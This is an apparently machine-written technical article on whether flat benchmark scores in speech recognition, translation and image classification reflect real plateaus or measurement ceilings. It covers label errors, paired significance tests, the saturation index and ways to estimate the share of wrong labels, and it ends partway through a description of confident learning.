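# Telling real capability plateaus from measurement ceilings in speech recognition, translation and image classification

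## What a flat score can mean

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as photographs to name or recorded speech to transcribe, with a scoring rule and a reference for each item, which is the answer counted as correct. The best score on a new benchmark often climbs for some years and then levels off. This can happen for two reasons, which look the same on a chart. The systems may have stopped getting better at the task, which is a capability plateau. Or they may still be improving without the score showing it, because the test has a measurement ceiling, which is the best score (or lowest error rate) that a flawless system could be expected to get on a flawed test.

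On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best classifier of 2021 named 91% of the test images correctly, and the top score rose by 0.1 percentage point in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). Vanessa Parli, who helped steer the institute's annual AI survey, concluded that "there just isn't really any improvement to be made" and called for new benchmarks.

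Several explanations fit that curve. The classifiers may have stopped improving. So many labels may be wrong that a better classifier doesn't score higher. The test may be too small or too easy to separate the leaders. The metric, the rule that turns answers into a number, may no longer track quality. On tasks scored by people, the raters may expect more than they used to.

### How each task gets its score

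Speech recognition uses the word error rate (WER), which is the number of errors in a system's transcript divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) describes how software aligns the two transcripts using as few edits as possible. The software then counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words). If the reference is "the train to Leeds leaves at five from platform four" and the system writes "the train Leeds leaves at nine from the platform four", the system has dropped "to", replaced "five" with "nine" and added "the". That is three errors against ten reference words, so the WER is 30%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

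WER weighs all three errors equally, though only one of them would make the passenger miss the train. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which WER correlated poorly with people's judgement of transcripts. WER also depends on spelling conventions. A correct "5" for "five" counts as an error unless the software first rewrites both transcripts in a common style, a step called normalization. On clean recordings WER is approaching zero, as *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out, and when two systems differ by a few words in a thousand, the treatment of digits can outweigh the real difference between them. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) standardizes the calculation for 86 systems on 12 datasets, so that at least the same rules apply to all of them.

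Image classification uses top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a system's first guess matches the label. ImageNet in its usual form has 1,000 categories and gives each image exactly one label, which does not suit many photographs. One image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. All of these are ImageNet categories, but a system that answers "desk" gets no credit. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images on which researchers usually report this score. They found objects from several categories in 33.3% of the images and no valid category in 3.8%. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on images with no valid category. That is some 6,000 images, compared with about 50 for the improvement of 2022.

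Translation has no single right answer, so its scores depend on comparison or judgement. An automatic metric usually compares a system's output with a human reference translation. Simple metrics such as chrF count the runs of characters that the two texts share. Learned metrics such as XCOMET are neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings, and some learned metrics use only the source text and the output, without a reference. A more expensive method is to hire professional raters, who mark the errors in each translation and how serious they are.

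Automatic metrics and human raters can disagree badly. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Human reference translations also no longer reliably beat machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined WMT's detailed human error annotations and found that the human reference ranked first in none of the three language pairs annotated in 2024. From 2022 to 2024, raters marked errors in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. A metric that rewards closeness to such a reference may give a better translation a lower score.

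### What each explanation predicts

When a score is flat, researchers can correct the references, collect new test items, or compare old and new systems directly. The possible explanations for the flat score predict different results from these checks. In the table, "old" systems date from the start of the flat stretch and "new" systems from its end.

| Explanation | If researchers correct the references | If researchers collect new items | If judges compare old and new systems side by side |
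|---|---|---|---|
| The systems have stopped improving | Scores may shift, but new systems gain no lead over old ones | New systems do no better than old ones, even on hard items with sound references | Judges choose old and new about equally often |
| The references are wrong too often | New systems pull ahead | New systems pull ahead if the new references are sound; the score is flat again if the same errors recur | Judges prefer the new systems |
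| The test is too small or too easy | Little changes | More items, or harder ones, separate the systems | Judges prefer the new systems on hard inputs and see ties on easy ones |
| The metric no longer tracks quality | Little changes | Scores stay flat under the old metric | Judges prefer the new systems, although the metric rates them equal |
| Users judge by a higher standard | Nothing changes, since the ratings need no reference | Ratings stay flat | Judges prefer the new systems, and old systems get lower ratings than they got when they were new |

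The last column is the most useful for detecting a capability plateau, since only a plateau predicts a draw on hard inputs. Direct comparison also keeps working for a while after a test has saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that judging answers in pairs, on questions that several models could already solve, predicted the capability of newer models with 0.19 times the squared error of the baseline method. The ratio rose to 0.49 under the strictest definition of a solved question, so very easy questions make this method less effective too. A draw can also mean that the judges were too few or lacked the skill to see the difference.

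If bad labels were hiding progress, correcting them should widen the gap between old and new systems. A higher score for every system is much weaker evidence of hidden progress. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that corrections to ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that classifiers tend to get wrong, raised the best model's score from 42.2% to 55.5%, but no top-ten model moved by more than one place. The bad labels had lowered the scores without hiding which models were ahead. On ordinary ImageNet, the corrections by Volkov and colleagues added 5.1 points to the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, and only 0.05 to that of EVA-02, the strongest specialist classifier in their comparison. Their scoring also accepts any valid label for an image with several, so part of any rise comes from a more lenient rule.

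New test sets tend to differ from old ones in several ways at once. For WMT's 2025 test, Kocmi and colleagues used a model to estimate how hard each candidate document would be to translate, and in three subject areas they kept only the hardest. They also wrote new references and lengthened the texts. If old and new systems score differently on a set like that, a plateau is no longer a good explanation for the earlier flat score, but it's still unclear which fault in the earlier test caused it.

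The best evidence on rising standards comes from a neighbouring field, synthesized speech, where listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) describes a repeat test in which three older systems kept their order but scored a full point lower when listeners heard them next to modern ones. A score that stays at 4 for many years could therefore hide considerable improvement. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) dealt with this problem by putting 187 systems from different years, including human speech, into a single listening test. It found that the gap between the best system and natural speech narrowed over the years, although one unusually good system in 2010 broke the pattern.

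### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, although people often call any flat benchmark "saturated". In both cases, the top systems can't be told apart by their scores. A benchmark is saturated if those scores are also close to the measurement ceiling, and it has stagnated if they are not known to be close to it. For example, if a test's labels allow at most 96%, the test is saturated when the five best systems score between 94% and 95%, and it has stagnated when they score between 44% and 45%.

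Once a test is saturated, another year of flat scores provides almost no information about the systems, which may be improving quickly or not at all. If the test was sound, saturation can mean that systems have mastered what it covers. Under stagnation, the score still has room to rise, so a flat score is at least some evidence of a real obstacle. That obstacle may be temporary. In their conference slides for the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, as a case where stagnation can end with a breakthrough in how developers build models.

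A flat score may also come from a flaw in the test. OpenAI reported that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, had checks that rejected working solutions. Akhtar and colleagues use this as an example of how an evaluation can cause a plateau. Telling saturation from stagnation therefore requires an estimate of the test's ceiling, and such estimates are rare. In their survey of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues used the highest observed score in place of the ceiling. This is practical, but it cannot show whether models have reached the limit of the test or the field has stopped improving.

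### Human performance is a baseline

The human score is a risky substitute for an unknown ceiling because systems can surpass it, as they did on ImageNet. The yearly ImageNet contest counted an answer as correct if the label was among a system's first five guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. A trained human gets about 5% wrong. The winner's error rate fell below that in 2015, to 3.57%, and reached 2.25% in 2017. Treating 5% as the limit in 2014 would have ruled out more than half of the improvement made over the next three years.

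A human baseline is the score that particular people achieved under particular conditions. A claim of human parity means that a system does as well as people under a stated test procedure, so it doesn't show how much further systems can improve. The benchmark may also still be useful after parity, because it may measure differences between systems that score above the human baseline.

Agreement between human annotators is an equally poor ceiling, though researchers often use it as one. Suppose two people sort items into two classes, and each independently picks the right class 80% of the time. They agree when both are right (64% of items) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree on 68% of items. A flawless system would agree with each of them on 80%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the effect in simulation.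 They trained a simple classifier on the labels of two error-prone simulated annotators and measured agreement by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. The classifier scored 0.67 against the annotators, who scored only 0.58 against each other. To score higher than the annotators, the model needs most of the information they use; without it, the model scores lower.

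Belief in this false ceiling has cost money. Richie and colleagues point to 2015 work on word similarity in which researchers saw that systems had reached the level of human agreement on the existing datasets, concluded that those datasets could not measure further progress, and collected a new one. The old datasets could probably have been used for longer.

### What a wrong reading costs

Mistaking a measurement ceiling for a capability plateau makes a forecast too low, and the opposite mistake makes it too high. For example, extending ImageNet's curve from 2021 and 2022 would give a gain of a tenth of a point a year and a score of about 92% in 2031, even if image classifiers had become much more capable by then.

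Benchmark optimization is a gain in score that comes from features of one benchmark rather than from doing the task better, so counting it as progress makes the forecast too high. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tests for it in speech recognition using recordings whose reference transcript contains a mistake. A system that follows the audio should not reproduce the mistake. Many of the highest-scoring models on two public benchmarks tended to reproduce the benchmark's transcript even where the audio contradicted it. This lowers their WER but doesn't benefit people who use them for dictation.

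Both distortions can affect the same curve. A classifier that scores 91% on ImageNet disagrees with about 4,500 of the 50,000 labels. If Volkov and colleagues are right that some 6,000 labels are wrong, it must have matched a wrong label at least 1,500 times, and a flawless classifier would have scored no more than about 88%. The best systems were losing points for correct answers where the labels were wrong and gaining points for incorrect ones because they had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, and the flat line of 2021 and 2022 is the net result.

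## Testing whether the leading systems can still be told apart

The first check on a flat score is whether the test could have shown an improvement. Every test has a resolution, the smallest true difference between two systems that it can reliably detect. A measured gap below the resolution may be luck, and a real gap of that size may not show up. This check can be done without new labels or recordings, using the number of test items and, ideally, a list of which items each system got right.

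The test is worth running on two pairs of systems, with the same arithmetic for both. Comparing the current leaders with each other shows whether the benchmark can still rank them, and comparing today's leader with the leader from the start of the flat stretch shows whether the score has really been flat.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of items that the designers could have used. A system has some true accuracy p on the whole pool, and its score on the sample is an estimate of p. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A right answer is 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p. A wrong answer is p below the average and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

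p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error (SE) is the square root of the result, and it gives the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a system with 95% accuracy on 10,000 items, the standard error is √(0.0475/10,000) = 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points. About 95% of samples of this size would give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the system's true accuracy, so the margin is 0.43 points either way. For a classifier with 91% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.13 points, which is larger than the 0.1-point improvement in 2022.

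The formula assumes that the items are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has roughly 16 questions per passage, and a system that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP. Speech tests have the same problem because they contain many recordings of each speaker, and so do translation tests because they contain sentences from the same document. One remedy is to draw whole speakers or documents at random many times, allowing repeats, and measure how much the score varies between draws. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that does this for any grouped items.

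### Why two systems need a paired test

Suppose system A scores 95.0% on 10,000 items and system B scores 94.5%. If each had answered its own random sample, the two variances would add, and the standard error of the gap would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 0.32 points. The 0.5-point gap is 1.6 times that standard error. Two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that big about 11% of the time, so the result is inconclusive by the usual 5% standard.

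But A and B normally answer the same items, and they tend to fail on the same ones. If the sample contains many blurred photographs, both scores fall and the gap between them hardly changes. The unpaired formula ignores this correlation, so it overstates the uncertainty about the gap. On ImageNet the overlap is large. If two classifiers with 75% accuracy made their mistakes independently, both would be right on 56% of images and both wrong on 6%, so their results would match on about 62%. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) cites earlier work by Mania and colleagues in which the results of ImageNet models matched about 25 percentage points more often than independence predicts.

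A paired test uses this overlap. The best-known one for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts from a table of agreements and disagreements. Here is one that fits the scores of A and B:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 9,235 | 265 | 9,500 |
| **A wrong** | 215 | 285 | 500 |
| **Total** | 9,450 | 550 | 10,000 |

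The 9,235 items that both systems got right and the 285 that both got wrong don't help show which is better. On the other 480 items, only one system was right, A on 265 and B on 215. If the systems were equally good, each of these 480 items would be like a coin toss. A would be right on 240 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √480/2, or about 11. Its actual count of 265 is 2.3 standard deviations above that average.

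McNemar's formula for the same comparison gives (265 − 215)²/480 = 5.2, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives a p-value of about 2.5%. The paired test therefore provides reasonable evidence that A is better, although the unpaired test on the same two scores was inconclusive. When there are only a few dozen disagreements, the exact calculation is safer than the formula.

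Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used an exact version of this test to check whether compressing a language model had damaged it. They could attribute drops in accuracy as small as 0.3% to real damage. In their typical case, where the two versions get about half the items right and disagree on about a tenth, the unpaired formula overstates the uncertainty by a factor of 2.2. They also point out that removing items on which two systems are sure to agree does not make the test less sensitive. A benchmark on which every leading system scores 95% consists mostly of such items. In the example, 9,520 of the 10,000 items do not affect the result.

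Leaderboards seldom allow a paired test, because many publish only total scores. Chandrahas had only totals when re-analysing nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were indistinguishable from chance. They measured 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, on a test larger than most. Item-level data could have reduced the number of doubtful gaps but not increased it.

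Each of those three gaps would have met the 5% standard if it had been the only one tested. They failed because nine models make 36 pairs, and 36 comparisons at the 5% level can be expected to produce one or two false alarms. Chandrahas therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. Paired testing helps here too. *Cold Case* (2019), a study of the handwritten digits in the MNIST benchmark, gives an example in which one classifier would still be judged worse than another even if theirs were one of 4,545 such comparisons.

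### How many items a small gap needs

The number of items needed depends on how often the two systems disagree. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/g²,

where g is the true gap and d is the share of items on which the systems disagree. The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Since g is squared, a gap one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many items.

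*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides a realistic value for d. Across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, Wang found that the variance of the item-by-item difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's answers. Near 95% accuracy, the two models would therefore disagree on about 4.75% of items, roughly as in the example above. Image classifiers and speech recognizers could deviate from this pattern, so the table also shows a pair that disagrees on only 2% of items.

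| True gap near 95% | Paired, 2% disagreement | Paired, 4.75% disagreement | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,600 items | 3,700 items | 8,200 items |
| 0.2 points | 39,000 items | 93,000 items | 190,000 items |

Many benchmarks can detect a one-point gap between systems scoring near 95%, but very few can detect a gap of 0.2 points. ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough to detect a gap that small only if the two classifiers rarely disagree. For the 0.1-point gain in 2022 to be detectable, the old and new leaders would have to disagree on fewer than about 0.6% of the images. That is unlikely for two separately developed classifiers that each get 9% wrong. A year of nearly flat ImageNet scores was therefore weak evidence of a plateau, even setting aside any problems with the labels.

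Smaller tests are much worse at telling systems apart. According to Wang, HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, can separate two language models with around 50% accuracy only if their scores differ by about 11 points, or 8 points with pairing. Language models give different answers to the same question on different runs. Averaging over many runs removes the noise this causes and, together with pairing, reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging doesn't help with an ordinary image classifier, which gives the same answer every time. Separating image classifiers with closer scores requires more items, or items on which they are more likely to disagree.

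*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a typical translation test set of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a true one-point difference in BLEU, an automatic metric that counts word sequences shared with the reference. It found worse problems in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, where several test sets were too small for most attempted comparisons with the best existing model.

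Two systems may differ even when a test fails to find a difference between them. Any claim of a tie should therefore include the gap's margin of error, which shows how large a difference the data still allow. Even systems that answer every item correctly may differ in ability. In the pairwise comparisons of *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, much of the evidence of such differences came from the models' written reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the judge made predictions of capability three to four times less accurate in coding, cybersecurity and science. But the method was least reliable when capabilities jumped. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and write out long chains of intermediate steps.

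### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure that anyone could calculate from a public leaderboard, without item-level data. Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean that the top systems are harder to separate. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5.
2. Replace the number of items n with an effective test size, n^α. The default is α = 0.5, which is the square root of n.
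3. Calculate the standard error of the gap with the unpaired formula, using the effective test size: SE = √((s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5))/n^α). Divide the gap by it to get the normalized range, R = (s1 − s5)/SE.
4. The index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the five scores are identical and falls quickly once the gap exceeds the standard error.

An index of at least 0.9 counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and below 0.01 as very low.

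Take a benchmark with 10,000 items, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 94%. The result depends almost entirely on α:

| α | Effective test size | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 points | 0.03 | 0.999 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.2 points | 0.31 | 0.91 | Very high |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.32 points | 3.1 | 0.00007 | Very low |

With α = 1, the index uses the real number of items, and the gap is three times its standard error, so an unpaired comparison of the two systems would find it significant. The default setting treats the benchmark as having 100 items and puts it in the highest saturation category. With these numbers, any spread of less than about two points among the top five counts as high saturation, although a paired test on 10,000 items could usually detect a gap of 0.6 points. A high index is therefore weaker evidence that the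 leading systems can't be told apart than a non-significant test result.

Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 as a compromise because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. With α = 1, the index would also show low saturation for systems that don't differ at all. Five equally good systems would still get different scores by chance, and if their errors were independent, the best and worst would typically be about 1.6 standard errors apart, giving an index of about 0.07. The index is not a proper test of whether the leaders differ with either setting.

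In the study, changing α from 0.5 to 0 or to 1 left the ranking of the benchmarks largely intact, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92. But only 23% of benchmarks stayed in the same category when α changed to 0, and only 18% when it changed to 1. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. Using the top three systems instead of the top five left 48% in the same category. The index is a reasonable way to compare how saturated benchmarks are, but a label such as "very high saturation" means little without the value of α.

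### What the index found across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks for language models. The study covered only text, so the sample includes the WMT translation tests but no speech or image benchmarks. With the default settings, saturation was high for 15 benchmarks and very high for 14, together about half the sample. That proportion depends on α = 0.5 and on the cut-off at 0.7, so it is less secure than the comparisons between benchmarks.

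Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant by itself. Saturation was high or very high in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. In a regression that included many properties, age and test size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Age may matter because developers keep tuning their systems to a fixed target, but the study could not establish the cause.

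Larger test sets were associated with lower saturation, as one would expect, since standard errors shrink as tests grow. But part of this association comes from how the index is calculated. Scores of 95% and 94% give an index of 0.99 on a test with 100 items, 0.91 with 10,000 and 0.38 with a million. Larger tests would therefore tend to have a lower index even if size had no effect on how close the leaders' scores were.

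Keeping the test items secret made no detectable difference to whether a benchmark saturated. Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets in their conference slides among the "myths" about what prevents saturation, but that goes further than the data allow, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturate at the same rate as the rest, about half, all four would escape saturation by chance one time in 16. So even if none of the four had saturated, the result would not have met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Another version of the paper by Akhtar and colleagues counts eight private benchmarks, still a small number. Secrecy may also protect against other problems, such as systems memorizing the answers, even if it doesn't keep the leaders' scores apart.

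The result on expert curation is more encouraging but tentative. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including ARC-AGI, still distinguished the leading systems after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older on average, and a sample of 60 is too small to clearly separate the effect of crowdsourcing from that of age. The paper's abstract reports the benefit of expert curation without this caveat.

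### The index has no independent ceiling

The index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster. It uses the best observed score as a proxy for the ceiling, so the leading system is at the ceiling whatever its score.

This can give odd results. If the top five systems on the 10,000-item benchmark scored between 44% and 45%, the default index would be 0.98, higher than the 0.91 for scores between 94% and 95%. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions for language models, is a real example from the study. Its index was 0.99 with top scores around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had a lower index of 0.92, although its top five scores were between 98.2% and 99.2%, with almost no room for improvement.

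A high index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, and neither can a paired test that finds no significant difference, because both measure only the differences between systems. Telling the two apart requires a separate estimate of the ceiling, which depends on how many of the references are wrong.

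## Estimating the best score the labels allow

If researchers know what share of a test's labels is wrong, they can calculate the test's measurement ceiling. They can also use a system's score to calculate the share of items it truly gets wrong.

### From wrong labels to a ceiling

Call the share of items that a system truly gets wrong e, and the share of items with a wrong label η (the Greek letter eta). Suppose the two kinds of error are independent, so that the system fails on mislabelled items as often as on any others. System and label are then both right on (1 − e)(1 − η) of the items, and these count as correct. The system also gets a point if it gives the same wrong answer as the label, but with many classes this rarely happens by chance. The observed error E is therefore about

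E = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − η) = e + η − eη.

A flawless system has e = 0 and an observed error of η, so the measurement ceiling is an accuracy of 1 − η. Solving for e gives

e = (E − η)/(1 − η).

Here are the results for a system near the ceiling and for one far from it:

| Wrong labels (η) | True error if the observed error is 6% | True error if the observed error is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.1% | 27.1% |
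| 5% | 1.1% | 26.3% |
| 6% | 0% | 25.5% |
| 7% | −1.1% (impossible) | 24.7% |

An extra point of label error hardly matters for the weaker system, but it can determine whether the stronger one has any room left to improve. A negative result means that the estimate of η is too high or that the errors are not independent.

The formula also shows how wrong labels make progress look slow. With η = 5%, a fall in the observed error from 8% to 6% means the true error fell from 3.2% to 1.1%. The system makes two-thirds fewer mistakes, but the observed error falls by only a quarter. The absolute difference between the two scores barely changes, because independent label errors multiply it by 1 − η, which here reduces it from 2.1 points to 2.0.

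### How many labels to check

Reviewers can estimate η by checking a random sample of the labels. The formula for the standard error of a score applies here too, with η in place of p. For a margin of h either way at 95% confidence, they need

n = 1.96² × η(1 − η)/h²

labels. If η is about 5% and the margin is one percentage point, n is about 1,800. If η is 10%, it is about 3,500.

Near the ceiling, even that margin is too wide. If the observed error is 6% and η is between 4% and 6%, the true error could be anywhere from zero to 2.1%. Narrowing the margin to a quarter of a percentage point takes about 29,000 labels, or about 7,400 if the test has only 10,000 items, because the sample then covers most of the test.

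It takes less work to score the system directly on the corrected sample. If reviewers have settled the right answers for 1,800 random items and the system gets 1.1% of them wrong, the margin on its true error rate is about half a percentage point. This calculation doesn't assume that the errors are independent.

These sample sizes rest on a normal approximation. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods for estimating the share of wrong labels in 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The normal approximation required 1,481 reviews, and Serfling's inequality, which holds for any pattern of errors, required 4,154. The paper's own method needed a median of 603. It predicts which groups of records are likely to contain errors, samples large groups with uncertain error rates more often, and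 reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Reviewers can stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. The method suits the Kenyan data because errors there clustered strongly by camera station. On relabelled ImageNet images, the normal approximation needed fewer reviews than the new method, though without the same guarantee.

### When the errors are not independent

Hard items tend to mislead annotators and systems alike. A blurred photograph is more likely than a clear one to have a wrong label, and a classifier is more likely to misjudge it. To allow for this, let w be the share of items on which system and label are both wrong, and m the share on which they are wrong in the same way. Then, if each item has one right answer,

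e = E − η + w + m,

with no assumption about independence. Take the observed error of 6% and η = 5% again. If the system fails on two-fifths of the mislabelled items, w is 2%, and the true error is 3% instead of 1.1%. If it also gives the same wrong answer as the label each time, m is 2% as well, and the true error is 5%.

If w and m are unknown, we can conclude only that e lies between E − η and E + η, or between 1% and 11% in the example. The formula's 1.1% is close to the lowest, and so most favorable, error rate in that range.

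Systems can also learn the annotators' habits and score above the supposed ceiling, as the best ImageNet classifiers appear to have done. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes an extreme case. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which systems sort into 16 types, such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven volunteers spent about two years checking every page. They found that 3.8% of the pages belonged to a different type from the one on the label, 5.2% belonged to none of the 16, and another 1.5% fitted both the labelled type and a second one.

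Excluding pages that fit two types, 9.0% of the labels are wrong, so the ceiling should be 91%. The best published system has an accuracy of 98.8%. If the test pages are like the rest, it must have matched at least 87% of the wrong labels. The formula would give it a true error of −8.6%.

It could do this because the errors follow patterns that also appear in the training data. When the reviewers found a better type for a page labelled "letter", it was "memo" 84% of the time. Hundreds of pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set.

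*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against pooled human labels as a special case of a lower bound on true accuracy. When a system's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, the system is at least as accurate as its score. A system that has learned the annotators' mistakes can be less accurate than its score, so researchers need evidence that a system has not learned them before they use its score as a lower bound.

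### Rechecking a random sample

Having experts relabel a random sample is the most direct way to estimate η, but the experts' judgement then becomes the standard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compares two relabellings of ImageNet and finds that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. One finds that 11.1% of the labels are wrong, and the other 15.7%. A one-point margin of error from a sample of 1,800 items covers sampling error, but not a 4.6-point difference over what counts as wrong.

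Reviewers' mistakes matter most when few labels are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the wrong labels but also reject 2% of the right ones, a true η of 5% will look like 6.4%, because right labels far outnumber wrong ones. If the reviewers' error rates are known, a correction recovers the true value: (6.4 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 5%. Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect one, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of their methods, lists several algebraic corrections of this type.

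A sample can also miss errors that become obvious only across many items. An earlier study by Larson, Leach and their colleagues checked 16,000 training pages of RVL-CDIP and estimated that 8.1% had wrong labels. The full review found wrong labels on 9.0% of the training pages, and the difference is about twice the earlier estimate's margin of error. Press releases, for example, appear under both "news article" and "presentation", and the reviewers noticed how uneven the split was only after seeing much of both categories.

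### Agreement between annotators

Many datasets come with a figure for how often two annotators agreed, which is an indirect guide to η. If each annotator errs independently at rate a and there are many classes, they agree on about (1 − a)² of the items. Agreement of 90% then implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. But annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree on wrong labels, so η may be higher than this. It may be lower if the final label is a majority vote among several people.

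Published agreement figures often use a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can't replace raw agreement in this calculation because it depends on how common each class is. Two annotators who agree on 95% of items have a kappa of 0.90 if they each use two classes equally often, but only 0.47 if they each put 95% of the items in the same class. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) discusses such effects of label imbalance and recommends reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement with the coefficient.

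*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) hypothesised that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper limit for classifiers, but the simulations by Richie and colleagues contradict this as a general rule. One counterexample from real data is *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), which tested models that judge whether a recording of brain activity is normal. Earlier studies had found that human raters agree on 82% to 88% of such recordings. This range did not limit the models on a dataset labelled by a single team, apparently because they could learn that team's judgement. The result is little evidence of whether the team was right.

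The Twitter study also measured how often annotators agreed with themselves when they labelled the same post twice. Self-agreement was almost always higher than their agreement with each other. Measuring it reveals careless slips but not a consistent misunderstanding of the instructions, because the annotator makes the same mistake both times.

### Agreement among models

If several sources make independent errors, researchers can estimate the accuracy of each without knowing any right answers. Take a task with two classes, and suppose that the labels and two models all make such errors, equally often in both classes. Two sources with accuracies p and q then agree on a share a of the items, where

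2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Suppose the labels agree with model A on 86% of items and with model B on 81.5%, while A and B agree on 78%. For these agreement rates a, 2a − 1 is 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.81. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, which equals 2p − 1, where p is the labels' accuracy. The labels are therefore 95% accurate, and their error rate η is 5%.

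*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses a fourth classifier to check the independence assumption. Four classifiers form four groups of three, and each group gives its own estimates. In the paper's experiments, the estimates were consistent when the classifiers' errors were nearly uncorrelated and conflicted when the correlations were large.

Models trained on the same data often fail this check. If A and B share mistakes, they agree too often, and the calculation underestimates how accurate the labels are. It overestimates label accuracy if both models have learned the errors in the labels.

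### Confident learning

Confident learning uses a single model's probabilities to estimate η and to pick out suspicious labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the method, which works as follows:

1. Train a model on part of the data and have it give a probability for every class on the remaining items. Rotate the parts until each item has probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
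2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all items with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. Count the item in a table by its given label and this likely true class. Leave it out if no class reaches its threshold.
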